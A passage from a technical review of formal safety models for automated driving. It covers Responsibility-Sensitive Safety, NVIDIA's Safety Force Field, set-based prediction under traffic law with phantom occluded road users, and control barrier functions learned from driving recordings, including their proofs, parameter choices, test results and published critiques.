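The parameter values still need to be settled, and published examples give quite different gaps. Hasuo and Intel's library both use 4 m/s² for the rear car's braking and 8 m/s² for the front car's. Hasuo's example has a response time of 0.3 seconds and an acceleration of 2 m/s², while Intel suggests 1 second and 3.5 m/s². With both cars travelling at 30 m/s, Hasuo's values give a gap of 70 m and Intel's give 116 m.

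A legal limit on braking would be hard to defend. Intel questions whether anyone could or should limit braking to less than a car is physically capable of, and considers a limit on acceleration more likely. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, add that too strict a braking limit would lengthen stopping distances and increase other collisions, such as single-car crashes. (Intel funded their study and employed one of them.) Read literally, the rule would also forbid a driver who is being tailgated from braking at 10 m/s² to avoid hitting a child. Regulators could avoid this by treating $b_{\text{front}}$ purely as a planning assumption, but then the proof that universal compliance prevents all accidents would no longer hold.

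### Tests on recorded traffic

Recorded driving can show whether a set of values suits real traffic. Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, took 6,146 car-following scenarios, 223 of them near-crashes, from a study of everyday driving in Shanghai. They built RSS into two standard controllers for the following car. Because the original rule kept needlessly large gaps, they replaced the rear car's assumed maximum acceleration during its response time with its acceleration at the previous moment, if positive. They also added a minimum gap for standing cars.

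With the modified rule, the cars drove faster on average, stayed closer together and accelerated more comfortably. Compared with the human drivers, RSS reduced the severity of at least 80 percent of the near-crashes. In most of these, the average lowest time to collision (the seconds left before impact if neither car changes speed) rose from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds with one controller and from 1.53 to 3.44 seconds with the other.

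In the worked example with a 1-second response, setting the rear car's acceleration to zero would shorten the gap from 103 m to 86 m. Intel had considered a similar shortcut and rejected it because the software would need to know about every acceleration, including unintended ones such as rolling down a slope, and because a legally fixed distance would apply regardless of what the car planned to do. The Shanghai results are good evidence that the original rule is too cautious for ordinary following, but they don't refute Intel's first objection. They also include few emergencies, so they are better evidence about normal traffic than about the hardest braking the rule should cover.

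Emergencies are scarce in driving data, which affects every attempt to fit the parameters to it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) selected 200 tight cut-ins from the same Shanghai study and calibrated RSS on those. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) describes a method that needs little crash data, because it fits the parameters to safe and critical driving together and checks one against the other, and evaluates the method on traffic in Los Angeles.

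### A machine-checked proof and some ambiguous words

The arithmetic of RSS has held up well under scrutiny. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining software decisions with continuous motion. They proved that cars obeying the longitudinal rules never collide, whether they drive in the same direction or toward each other. The same-direction proof rests on a condition that stays true throughout the drive, namely that the rear car's stopping point never passes the front car's:

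$$x_r+\frac{v_r^2}{2b_{\text{own}}}\le x_f+\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{front}}}$$

Here $x_r$ and $x_f$ are the positions of the two cars. Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the safe distance is minimal. If the cars start any closer together, some sequence of permitted actions ends in a collision. An engineer who wants a shorter gap therefore has to change the assumptions.

They translated the verified model into Python in a way that preserves the proof, and derived a monitor that compares a running controller with the model. In one test, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one time step too long. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, early enough that the proper response would have prevented the crash that followed. The work doesn't cover the sideways rules. The longitudinal proofs don't carry over directly, because a car has to stop before it can reverse but can change its sideways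 direction at any moment.

The five rules have proved more ambiguous in words than the formulas. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated some of them into deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Even "don't hit the car ahead" has two readings. It may require a car to ensure that no collision happens, an obligation that lapses once a collision is inevitable. Or it may require only that the car not deliberately cause a collision, which the car can satisfy while leaving open whether one happens.

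The right-of-way rule was even harder to formalize. A first version required every car not to proceed unless all the others had given way. If a car was skidding into a junction and could not stop, this implied that it had to make all the others give way, which was beyond its control. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas fixed this by requiring that a car without the right of way not proceed. They also added a duty for the group to give someone the right of way, because otherwise four cars at a crossroads could wait forever. They left out the rules on limited visibility and avoidable accidents, which they considered too vague to formalize.

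### Ice, hills and better brakes

The RSS formula takes braking rates as given, although they depend on the tires, the road and the slope. Gravity works against the brakes downhill, and a car in a tight bend uses some of its grip to turn. Koopman and colleagues calculated that the safe gap at 25 m/s (90 km/h) is 1.4 m when the ego vehicle has excellent grip and the lead car very little, and 727 m when the ego vehicle is on ice and the lead car is not.

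The 727 m gap assumes that the lead car stops instantly. If the lead car instead brakes at up to 1 g, the gap shrinks only to 695 m. On ice, most of the gap comes from the ego vehicle's own lack of grip, so restricting the adversary set hardly reduces it.

In some situations, any following distance that other road users would tolerate is too short to be safe. In one example, the lead car slides through an icy valley and partway up the far side. The ego vehicle later slides to the bottom, where the lead car slides back down and hits it. Other examples are a boulder that stops the lead car and a cargo of slime eels spilled across the road.

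Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the conditions a car may meet into many small regions, such as flat dry highway or a steep icy hill, and proving safety separately within each. Software estimates which region the car is in and can switch regions early, for example before a bridge on a near-freezing day. This keeps following gaps short in good weather without giving up the proofs, but the safety guarantee applies only if the estimate is right. If the car meets a patch of ice the software hasn't detected, the estimate is wrong and the guarantee no longer holds. They acknowledge this limitation and prefer it to a supposedly worst-case number that is only probably true.

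They also found collisions that the formula misses. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, the front car brakes at no more than 3 m/s², and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² after a 1-second response during which it accelerates at 2 m/s². The rear car needs much less distance to stop than the front car, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car gains 2.5 m during its response time and another 2.5 m in the next second, before the speeds match. If the initial gap is less than 5 m, it hits the front car while both are moving. The original derivation and the machine-checked proof both exclude this case by assuming that the front car brakes harder. A car with good brakes behind a loaded truck doesn't meet that assumption. Koopman and colleagues therefore added a second calculation that finds the smallest gap during the maneuver.

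### Braking, swerving and third cars

At highway speed, steering around an obstacle can take less road than stopping. A car at 30 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 75 m to stop, while one that accelerates sideways at 4 m/s² moves over 2 m in one second, during which it travels 30 m down the road. Yet the basic proper response to danger ahead is to brake. A swerve may put the car in the path of someone who has done nothing wrong, and a proof that relied on swerving would have to show there is always room for it.

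This preference for braking is tied to the pairwise structure of RSS. The ego vehicle works out its proper response to each other car separately and applies the strictest of the resulting limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if a front car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, a car in the middle of a queue might have to brake and accelerate at the same time. The software would then have to consider all the cars together, which would take much more computation, and the inductive proof would no longer work.

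Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object that a car can obey RSS and still help cause an accident between two others. It might brake repeatedly, making the car behind it brake too, so that a third car hits the second. Or it might cross two lanes at once and startle a driver into hitting someone. In their logic, a car has facilitated an accident if it could have refrained from doing so but didn't, and they conclude that RSS permits this.

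The braking example is weaker than it looks, because the third driver can hit the second only by following too closely or responding too late. If everybody obeyed RSS, repeated braking would be only a nuisance. But RSS is also meant to compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes, and following too closely is a common one. A pairwise rule covers such mistakes only when they threaten the ego vehicle, which seems a real gap. A planner could partly close it by avoiding needless braking, although the pairwise rule does not require this.

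### Blameless and still in a crash

Hasuo concludes from the RSS principles that a vehicle that respects them is not legally responsible for an accident. Hasuo regards this as an answer to a serious commercial problem, since manufacturers currently cannot tell where their liability ends. The conclusion also gives manufacturers a reason to prefer a clear standard for avoiding blame to a demanding standard of safety. A car could be blameless in every crash and still crash more often than a careful human driver, who slows down when others behave badly.

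Rule five is meant to prevent this. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define an evasive maneuver as one that avoids a collision and ends the danger, assuming the other car carries on as it is. If the other driver has failed to respond properly and such a maneuver exists, the ego vehicle must perform it without violating its proper response toward any third car.

The rule has two practical limits. First, the ego vehicle's sideways acceleration during the maneuver may not exceed $a_{\text{lat}}$. With Intel's value of 0.2 m/s², the vehicle moves over by only 10 cm in one second and 40 cm in two. This low limit lets cars drive side by side, but it also rules out almost any useful swerve unless the designer sets a separate value for emergencies. Second, the extra duty applies only if some permitted maneuver avoids the collision completely. When a neighboring car swerves in and a crash is unavoidable,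 the basic response restricts only sideways movement, and the definition of evasive effort doesn't require the ego vehicle to brake to soften the impact. Engineers would surely add such braking, but the proof of blamelessness doesn't depend on it.

### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

The chipmaker NVIDIA published a rival model two years after RSS. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) bases the model on the single principle that every road user should carry out a safety procedure before it is too late. For a car, the procedure is to brake firmly to a stop while following the lane or, where there are no lanes, continuing straight or along the current curve.

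The software represents each road user's procedure as a volume in space and time. One edge comes from the least braking the procedure permits and the other from the hardest braking the vehicle can do. Nistér and colleagues call this volume the claimed set, because the road user in effect claims that stretch of road for those seconds. Two oncoming cars reach the critical moment, at which both must act, when their stopping distances add up to the gap between them.

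To decide which actions are acceptable, the software uses a safety potential $\psi$, which is zero while two claimed sets are apart and positive when they overlap. It depends on the state $x_A$ of one road user and the state $x_B$ of the other, so its rate of change splits into two parts:

$$\frac{d\psi}{dt}=\frac{\partial\psi}{\partial x_A}\cdot\dot{x}_A+\frac{\partial\psi}{\partial x_B}\cdot\dot{x}_B$$

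In the Safety Force Field, the rate of change of the safety potential between two road users is the sum of two parts, each depending on what one of them does. A road user's safety procedure never makes its part positive, because its claimed set doesn't grow while it carries out the procedure. Each road user must keep its part no higher than its safety procedure would. If both comply, the potential cannot rise, and claimed sets that don't overlap at the start never will.

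Ordinary duties follow from this without special rules. When one car follows another too closely, only the rear car has to brake, because only its braking reduces the overlap. A car that cuts in too closely must steer back, and accelerating helps. The car it cut off may brake and swerve away unless another road user on its other side limits it, in which case it can still use the safety procedure.

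A vehicle can swerve when that helps, but the safety guarantee depends on braking. Nistér and colleagues warn against relying on evasive maneuvers besides braking, because it is hard to predict how these will affect other road users.

### Two assumptions about other drivers

The Safety Force Field assumes that other drivers will carry out their own safety procedures. NVIDIA's software documentation describes a program that checks whether a proposed steering and acceleration command is safe if all road users carry out these procedures. If it isn't, the program corrects only the ego vehicle's command. A car driving steadily in the next lane claims only space in that lane, so it doesn't constrain the ego vehicle. If the car starts to drift over, its claimed set extends toward the ego vehicle, which must then respond. The model doesn't guarantee safety if the other driver continues to drift over.

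RSS instead reserves room in advance for a small drift. In the reachability framework of Leung and colleagues, the Safety Force Field allows each car a set of stopping procedures, whereas RSS uses a single deceleration. The Safety Force Field treats a state as unsafe if any pair of these procedures would lead to a collision.

The two models also differ in how they set the front car's braking limit. RSS uses a limit that regulators would set, possibly below what the car can do. Nistér and colleagues expect the limit to be the maximum physically feasible rate. This avoids having to tell drivers not to brake fully, but it requires longer gaps. They leave response time out of the core rule, and each manufacturer must add enough margin for its own delays.

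The assumption can be much broader for pedestrians. An inattentive pedestrian's "safety procedure" may be to run in any direction as fast as possible. The mathematics is unchanged, but the claimed set becomes large, so the car behaves cautiously. NVIDIA's model can therefore combine a narrow adversary set for drivers with one for children that includes almost everything physically possible.

Nistér and colleagues criticize rules that treat the two axes separately, as RSS does, because such rules prevent a car from nosing diagonally into a slow, crowded lane. The merging car enters the other car's path before it is fully ahead of it, so both distances count as unsafe. At 2 m/s, with a 2-second response time for the driver behind, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s², the RSS formula requires a gap of 12 m, which hardly anyone leaves in a traffic jam. NVIDIA was promoting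 a competing product, but the problem is real and affects the assertive driving that RSS was supposed to allow. In an article for developers, NVIDIA concedes that considering both axes together takes more computing power.

The two models also treat right of way differently. RSS includes priority in its definitions, so a car on a main road need not slow down merely because another is approaching a stop sign on a side road. The Safety Force Field ignores priority, so the car must brake even for a cyclist who has failed to yield. Nistér and colleagues handle yielding in a separate layer of software, so that an error about a traffic sign or the law cannot switch off collision avoidance. This addresses the worry about blamelessness more directly than rule five does. But standing still always satisfies the Safety Force Field, even in the middle of a junction, so the model does not prevent a car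 from staying stopped indefinitely.

### Supervising a learned planner

Both models leave the decision of where the car should go to a separate planner, which can be one that learned to drive from data. The 2017 Mobileye paper paired RSS with planning by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions work best. In *Planning Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Ng and Fenton (2019) describe the Safety Force Field as an independent supervisor of the main planner. If the learned planner proposes a dangerous command, the supervisor replaces it, and the safety proof does not depend on how the planner chose that command.

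*SafeCast* (2025) instead includes RSS limits in the training of a network that forecasts the motion of other vehicles. It estimates acceleration and braking limits from the recorded movements of the vehicles around the car, so that the limits adapt to the scene and are less cautious. But a few seconds of steady cruising show very little about how hard a vehicle can brake, and $b_{\text{front}}$ has to cover an emergency stop. Including a rule in training also makes compliant forecasts more likely without forcing the car to comply.

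A supervisor forces compliance, but it depends on what the sensors detect. Nistér and colleagues therefore calculate the constraints at the edge of each measurement's confidence interval, assuming that an obstacle is at its nearest plausible position and moving toward the car at its highest plausible speed. They propose handling outright errors, such as a missed pedestrian, by running the calculation on three or more separate perception systems and permitting only the commands that a majority of them allow.

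## Reachable sets limited by traffic law

Engineers at two companies wrote the rules behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the Safety Force Field, but traffic codes already define what drivers may do. German law also has a doctrine on how far drivers may rely on each other to comply. Matthias Althoff's research group at the Technical University of Munich uses traffic law to decide which movements of other road users to include in the adversary set.

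### The principle of trust

German courts developed the principle of trust (*Vertrauensgrundsatz*) in their judgments on road accidents. A driver who obeys the rules may rely on others to obey them too, unless something suggests they won't. For example, a driver on a priority road need not slow down at every side street in case a car pulls out. But if a car on a side street is approaching too fast to stop, the driver on the priority road can no longer rely on it to yield and must respond.

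The principle doesn't cover violations so common that an experienced driver expects them, and drivers who break the rules themselves generally cannot invoke it. The German road traffic code also makes an exception for children, elderly people and people in need of help. Section 3(2a) requires drivers to rule out any danger to them, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake. For example, a driver may trust an adult at the curb to wait but can't assume that a small child will.

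Some dangerous actions are lawful, so assuming that other drivers obey the law does not exclude them. Section 4(1) of the code requires drivers to keep enough distance to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, so sudden braking stays in the adversary set.

### From traffic rules to a set of positions

In *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, a dissertation from Althoff's group, Koschi (2021) requires the ego vehicle to be ready for every physically possible movement of other road users that traffic rules allow. This includes emergency braking, full acceleration and rapid lane changes, but not driving through a town at 120 km/h. The approach falls between predicting only the most likely movements and assuming the full worst case, in which a car could not safely pass an oncoming vehicle on a two-lane road.

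The group calls its goal legal safety. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) defines a legally safe car as one that never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules.

The computation is called set-based prediction, and the group's software tool for it is SPOT. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, take their legal limits from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, not from the German code. For each vehicle, the software computes several areas separately:

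- $O_{\text{acc}}$ is the area the vehicle can reach with an acceleration of up to 8 m/s² in any direction.
- $O_{\text{road}}$ is the area it can reach along lanes in its own direction, without reversing or exceeding the speed limit by more than 20 percent. Above 7 m/s its possible acceleration falls as its speed rises, because engine power is finite.
- $O_{\text{prio}}$ is the part of the road it may enter without taking someone else's right of way.
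- $O_{\text{turn}}$ is the area it cannot reach because its steering doesn't turn sharply enough.
- $O_{\text{safe}}$ is the space around the ego vehicle that it must leave free, for instance when merging in front.

The predicted set is what the first three areas have in common, minus the last two:

$$O = (O_{\text{acc}}\cap O_{\text{road}}\cap O_{\text{prio}})\setminus(O_{\text{turn}}\cup O_{\text{safe}})$$

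Each step keeps every lawful movement, so the resulting set contains them all. If the programmers leave out a traffic rule, the set is larger than necessary and the car drives more cautiously, but its guarantee still holds.

Deleting forbidden places from the map does not remove all illegal behavior. In a no-passing zone, a car could overtake illegally and return to its lane, where its position alone would not reveal the violation. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) compares deletion with a method that checks the rule over the whole movement and keeps only legal behaviors.

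Some of the limits have little basis in traffic law. By default, SPOT caps pedestrians' acceleration at 1 m/s² and their speed at 2 m/s, a brisk walk, although most people can run faster.

### An oncoming car crosses the center line

Suppose the ego vehicle and an oncoming car are each traveling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a straight two-lane road with a limit of 100 km/h. With Koschi and Althoff's default values, the prediction for the oncoming car goes through these steps:

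1. The software starts with what is physically possible. Two seconds from now, the car's center could be anywhere in a disk with a radius of 16 m, centered 40 m down the road. The disk covers both lanes.
2. It removes what the rules and the engine exclude. The lane rule confines the car to its own side, and limited engine power reduces the farthest point from 56 m to 45 m. The remaining strip lies in the car's own lane, between 24 m and 45 m ahead of it, and the ego vehicle can drive past.
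3. The oncoming car crosses the center line. At the next update, its measured position contradicts the lane rule, so the software stops applying the ban on wrong-way lanes to this car. Other oncoming cars are still assumed to keep to their side.
4. The new set covers both lanes. The ego vehicle's intended path now runs through it, so the software rejects the plan and the ego vehicle starts a fail-safe maneuver.

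If the car then breaks the remaining lane rule, the software also stops assuming that it will stay on the road. Numerical limits rise only as far as necessary. For example, a driver measured at 130 percent of the speed limit gets a new ceiling of 140 percent. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, the tool's web page, notes that dropping an assumption enlarges the predicted set and leaves the ego vehicle less room to drive.

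### Why safety carries over to the next cycle

The Munich group combines these predictions with online verification, in which software checks each plan while the car is driving. An ordinary planner proposes an intended path, perhaps using a forecast of what other road users will most likely do. The software accepts the path only if its first part avoids all the predicted sets and a fail-safe maneuver from the end of that part also avoids them. The maneuver must end in a state where the car can safely remain, such as standing still outside a junction.

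The car drives the first part while the software checks the next proposal. If the software accepts it, the car continues with the new plan and a new fail-safe maneuver. If not, the car carries out the fail-safe maneuver it already has. A car that starts in a safe state therefore always has a verified way to stop.

The old check remains valid as long as everyone obeys the law, measurement errors stay within their assumed bounds, and the car can follow the fail-safe maneuver as planned. The check covered every lawful movement by other drivers until the end of that maneuver, well beyond the next update, so new measurements can only show movements it already included.

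### A left turn and a pedestrian with a phone

Pek and colleagues tested the method on urban scenes recorded in real traffic. In one, the ego vehicle had to turn left across oncoming cars and a cycle lane. After 2.4 seconds the software began rejecting the intended paths, because it could not rule out a collision with an oncoming car before the cyclist had passed. The ego vehicle followed its fail-safe maneuver toward a stop before the junction. At 5.4 seconds the cyclist was clear, and the software approved a turn ahead of the oncoming traffic.

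In another scene, a pedestrian looking at his phone walked into the road. Jaywalking is illegal, so the standard set would have excluded it. Pek and colleagues had relaxed the limits for this man in advance because he was inattentive, so the first fail-safe maneuver kept the car behind him. When he crossed, the software rejected three intended paths in a row and the car slowed down. The scene shows that the method works once someone has put jaywalking in the set, but not that a car can tell which pedestrians need relaxed limits.

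They repeated both scenes with three planners, one of which ignored all other road users, and even that one caused no collision. At the junction it approached fast and then braked at up to 6 m/s², but it waited for less than 2 seconds. In the jaywalking scene it averaged 6.36 m/s, slightly more than the 6.09 m/s of a planner that did take others into account. Verification evidently doesn't have to make a car drive very slowly, but two scenes of about ten seconds each cannot show how often it would stop in a day's driving. The traffic was also recorded, so nobody in it could react to the car's braking.

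Five British academics criticized the paper in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction* to it. Benjamin Heydecker of University College London expected low speeds and stop-go movement. John McDermid of the University of York inferred from the speed plot of the left turn that the car was on a fail-safe path more than half the time, and warned that this could make it a nuisance and possibly unsafe. His estimate seems high for the first planner, because the software rejected that planner's paths for about three seconds of the ten-second plot. Harold Thimbleby of Swansea University objected that a stationary car is not always safe, for example on a motorway.

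In March 2019, Koschi and Althoff ran the prediction live in a BMW on four trips of 17 km each, on urban and rural roads around Munich. Authorities had not yet approved automated control, so the planner worked on the recordings afterward. It failed to find a safe path in only a few situations. In one of them, the software had no information about right of way, so the predicted set of an oncoming car extended across the ego vehicle's lane and blocked it.

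The software controlled a car in a parking lot at 2 m/s. The planner ignored pedestrians, but the car stopped when one blocked its path and set off again once the pedestrian walked away.

### Road users out of sight

A prediction that covers only visible road users misses hidden ones, such as a cyclist behind a bus. Because of this risk, German law, under section 3(1), requires drivers to go slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see. Set-based prediction accounts for hidden road users by placing phantom ones at the edge of the visible area. A phantom vehicle may have any speed from zero to the assumed maximum, so it represents every vehicle that might emerge there.

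In Koschi and Althoff's simulated junction, the sensors reached 33 m and other vehicles blocked part of the view. The software added three phantom vehicles, two phantom cyclists and 24 stationary phantom obstacles. It ignores places from which nobody could affect the ego vehicle, and it can drop a phantom if a nearer one already represents the same threat. Phantoms must also obey traffic law, so one oncoming phantom could not turn left across the path of the ego vehicle, which had the right of way.

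Traffic rules matter even more for hidden pedestrians. Suppose a pedestrian could step out from between parked cars and reach the ego vehicle's path in half a second. Even if the car reacts instantly and brakes at 8 m/s², it can stop in that time only if it is traveling at most 4 m/s (14 km/h). If the designer assumes that hidden pedestrians stay on sidewalks and crossings, the car can drive at normal speed. Near a school, the exception for children would require the low speed again.

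Researchers disagree about how much caution phantoms impose. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, a planner that used them avoided every collision in three intersection scenarios and still made reasonable progress. *Don't double it* (2026) objects that early methods assumed an infinitely long vehicle emerging at top speed, and that this assumption can cause deadlock in dense traffic and make the automated car unpredictable.

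Keeping track of what the car saw earlier removes some of this caution. Suppose a 30 m stretch of road was empty when a truck hid it one second ago. Another car entering from the open end at no more than 60 km/h can have covered only the first 17 m, so the remaining 13 m must still be empty. *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking* narrows the possible positions and speeds of hidden road users this way, so the car can drive more efficiently without losing the guarantee. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) goes further and keeps a hidden vehicle only if some possible past movement would have left it unseen in all the earlier frames.

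A planner can also prepare for what it may soon see. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes a contingency planner, which pairs an optimistic plan with a safe fallback. It builds a tree of possible speed profiles for the next five seconds. Each branch must avoid collisions if visible vehicles behave as forecast and no hidden road users appear. The car must also be able to stop safely from the end of each segment, allowing for everything that visible and hidden road users could do. The planner then picks the branch with the lowest combined penalty for jerky driving and deviations from the desired speed.

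They simulated a car driving over the crest of a hill at about 15 m/s, with its view shrinking from 50 m to 15 m. The car could brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, so at the crest it could stop within its view only from about 11 m/s. Nyberg and colleagues compared three planners, with and without a stationary vehicle hidden behind the crest:

- The planner that considered only visible vehicles kept its speed and could not stop in time for the hidden one.
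- The planner with a separate safety filter drove on normally for two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not anything was there. When the road was clear, it accelerated rapidly until the filter stopped it again.
- The contingency planner slowed down in advance. It could stop for the hidden vehicle, and the filter never had to intervene.

The second and third planners guarded against the same hidden vehicles, so the emergency braking came from reacting late, not from the size of the adversary set. However, the simulation had a single lane and perfect sensors, and the planner controlled only speed. Real junctions also require steering and have several hidden areas.

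### Checking a language model's driving decisions

Like the Safety Force Field, online verification can supervise any planner, even a large language model. In *SANDRA*, Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a written description of the traffic and asked it to rank three driving decisions, such as "accelerate and move to the right lane." Their software translates each decision into a logical formula and computes all the states the ego vehicle could reach while following the decision and avoiding the predicted sets of other vehicles. If no states remain at some point within the planning horizon, the software rejects the decision and tries the next. If all three fail, the car performs a fail-safe maneuver.

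In one German street scene, a user told the system to drive faster. GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate into the right lane. The software rejected this because the car would have had no collision-free state after 2.4 seconds. It also rejected changing lanes at constant speed, but accepted slowing down in the current lane.

Lin and colleagues then ran highway simulations of 30 steps each and compared their system with DiLu, another driving system built on a language model. They varied how the system predicted other vehicles and whether the ego vehicle's own plan had to satisfy three German traffic rules, on safe distance, unnecessary braking and speed. The results for dense four-lane traffic were:

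| System | Runs without a collision | Distance in completed runs | Steps spent in fail-safe braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 94.8 m | none available |
| SanDRA, most likely movements | 73.3% | 93.7 m | 6.8% |
| SanDRA, all lawful movements | 100% | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| SanDRA, most likely movements, ego rules checked | 96.7% | 68.4 m | 25.0% |
| SanDRA, all lawful movements, ego rules checked | 100% | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

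When the ego vehicle did not have to obey the three rules, preparing for all lawful movements eliminated the collisions but reduced the distance traveled by about 5 percent. Requiring it to obey the rules reduced the distance by another 21 percent, partly because most runs began with the ego vehicle too close to the car ahead, so it first had to brake to open a gap. Preparing for the larger set of movements also made the ego vehicle brake unnecessarily more often, and the average number of steps per run in which it complied with the rule against abrupt braking fell from 19.5 to 14.3.

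The simulated vehicles follow a standard car-following model, so the perfect score is little evidence of how the system performs around drivers who break the law. Speed is another obstacle, since GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer and a small model running locally took 0.67 seconds. The safety check took 0.033 seconds on average.

### Common violations and late corrections

Lin and colleagues left the formal traffic rules out of one test on recorded traffic because many of the human drivers had broken them. On the BMW drives, by contrast, the software rarely had to loosen its limits for motor vehicles. It raised their speed ceiling in 0.21 percent of predictions and dropped the lane or road limits in 2.27 percent. It dropped the road limit in 31 percent of predictions for cyclists and raised the speed ceiling in 5.8 percent of those for pedestrians. Koschi and Althoff attribute most of these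 cases to measurement errors and incomplete maps.

The low figure for speeding depends on the 20 percent tolerance. Someone driving at 59 km/h in a 50 km/h zone breaks the law but stays under the software's limit of 60 km/h. The tolerance resembles the German exception for common violations, and it makes the method more realistic. Engineers choose how much lawbreaking to expect, because the traffic code doesn't specify an amount.

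Legal safety, like blamelessness under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, doesn't rule out crashes that the automated car could have avoided. Ron Chrisley of the University of Sussex told the Science Media Centre that it would be "cold comfort" to victims' families that the car had not strictly caused such a crash. Pek and colleagues suggest letting operators widen the reachable set near schools, either for children or for all pedestrians. Chrisley replied that children also gather where there is no school, and doubted that the system could tell them from adults. If it can't, the designer has to widen the set for every pedestrian, which would slow the car on most city streets.

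The software may also restore a removed behavior too late. Suppose the oncoming car in the earlier example crosses the center line when it is 40 m away. The software corrects its prediction at once, but the stored fail-safe maneuver was checked against a set that excluded the ego vehicle's lane. If the ego vehicle immediately brakes at 8 m/s² and the other driver does nothing, they collide after 1.1 seconds instead of 1.0, at a closing speed of 31 m/s instead of 40, which is still likely to be fatal.

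A cut-in causes the same difficulty. If both cars travel at 30 m/s and can brake equally hard, a one-second reaction time requires a gap of 30 m. If another driver cuts in 10 m ahead and brakes at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle hits that car at a relative speed of 8 m/s, even if it brakes fully after the one-second delay. *Real-Time Capable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving Using Reachable Sets* (2023) acknowledges that an illegal cut-in can make a safe distance impossible. Its planner therefore treats the distance rule as the Stanford controller treated its safety condition, penalizing breaches heavily instead of forbidding them.

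Under the German principle of trust, a driver may no longer rely on another to obey the law once there are signs of a coming violation, whereas SPOT assumes compliance until the violation occurs. If the ego vehicle had begun braking one second earlier, when the oncoming car was 80 m away and drifting toward the line, it would have stopped with 5 m to spare. The other driver could still have hit it, but at 20 m/s instead of 31 m/s. Acting on such signs requires judging which drifts matter, because a car that brakes for all of them would brake for many drivers who were about to correct their course.

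## Limits learned from human driving and revised on the road

A traffic code defines what drivers may do, but recordings of real driving can help show how they behave when another car comes too close. Some researchers fit the control set to recordings before the ego vehicle sets off, while others write software that revises it during the drive based on what each nearby driver does.

### A limit that tightens as cars get closer

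In *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022) used recordings of the traffic weave, the lane swap from the Stanford trials, to learn how people steer and accelerate when another car threatens their safety. All the recordings showed safe driving, and the method assumes that reasonable drivers never enter a situation where they can no longer avoid a collision.

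A control barrier function turns that assumption into a limit on the controls. It is a quantity $b$ that is positive while the cars are apart and zero at the edge of the collision zone, which here is an ellipse around the other car. A driver must keep

$$\dot b\ge-\alpha(b),$$

where $\dot b$ is the rate at which $b$ changes and $\alpha$ is a function that is zero at the edge and rises with distance. A driver far away may approach quickly, and a driver at the edge may not approach at all. The pedals and steering wheel change the speed of approach before they change the distance, so Leung and colleagues apply the condition a second time, to the approach speed. This gives a limit on acceleration and steering.

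Suppose one car is closing in on another in a straight line, with a gap of $h$ meters and a closing speed of $c$ meters per second. If $\alpha$ is a straight line with a slope of 0.5 both times, the closing speed may rise by at most $0.25h-c$ m/s². With a gap of 20 m and a closing speed of 4 m/s, the closing speed may rise by up to 1 m/s². At the same closing speed but a gap of 10 m, it must fall by at least 1.5 m/s². With a slope of 1, it could still rise by up to 2 m/s² at 10 m, so a steeper line describes a driver who reacts later.

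The software fits these slopes to the recordings. Very steep lines would permit every recorded action but also almost everything else, so the fitting procedure penalizes both loose limits and recorded actions that break the limits. Leung and colleagues assumed the ego vehicle cannot observe the other driver's controls. They trained a neural network to predict a range for those controls and used the least favorable value in that range.

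### The worst responsible driver

They then added the learned limit to the worst-case game from the Stanford work. The limit applies to both cars' controls together, so the order of moves matters. If the other driver moved second, as in the ordinary game, that driver would have to choose a control that kept both cars within the limit. The ego vehicle would then be relying on the other driver to compensate for its choices.

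Leung and colleagues therefore reversed the order. The other driver moves first and may choose any control that leaves the ego vehicle at least one reply within the limit. The ego vehicle then has to find such a reply. They proved that this order gives the more cautious result. The other driver still tries to cause a collision, but only with controls that a responsible driver might use.

They compared four assumptions over a two-second horizon, for speeds of 15 to 30 m/s:

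| Assumption | Unsafe share of all states | Unsafe here but safe in the full worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Full worst case | 10.92% | – |
| Learned limits | 9.77% | 0.15% |
| Both cars brake fully without steering | 11.92% | 2.52% |
| Both cars keep their speed and heading | 12.22% | 2.79% |

The learned limits made the unsafe region about a tenth smaller. The last two assumptions produced larger unsafe regions than the full worst case because they also fix the ego vehicle's actions, so it cannot steer to avoid a collision.

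The average understates the benefit on a highway, because it includes cars pointing up to 72 degrees away from the road's direction. For two cars driving parallel at 18 and 25 m/s, the full worst-case analysis marked the neighboring lanes as unsafe, as it had in the Stanford trials. The learned unsafe region was much narrower, so a car could drive in the next lane without triggering an evasive maneuver.

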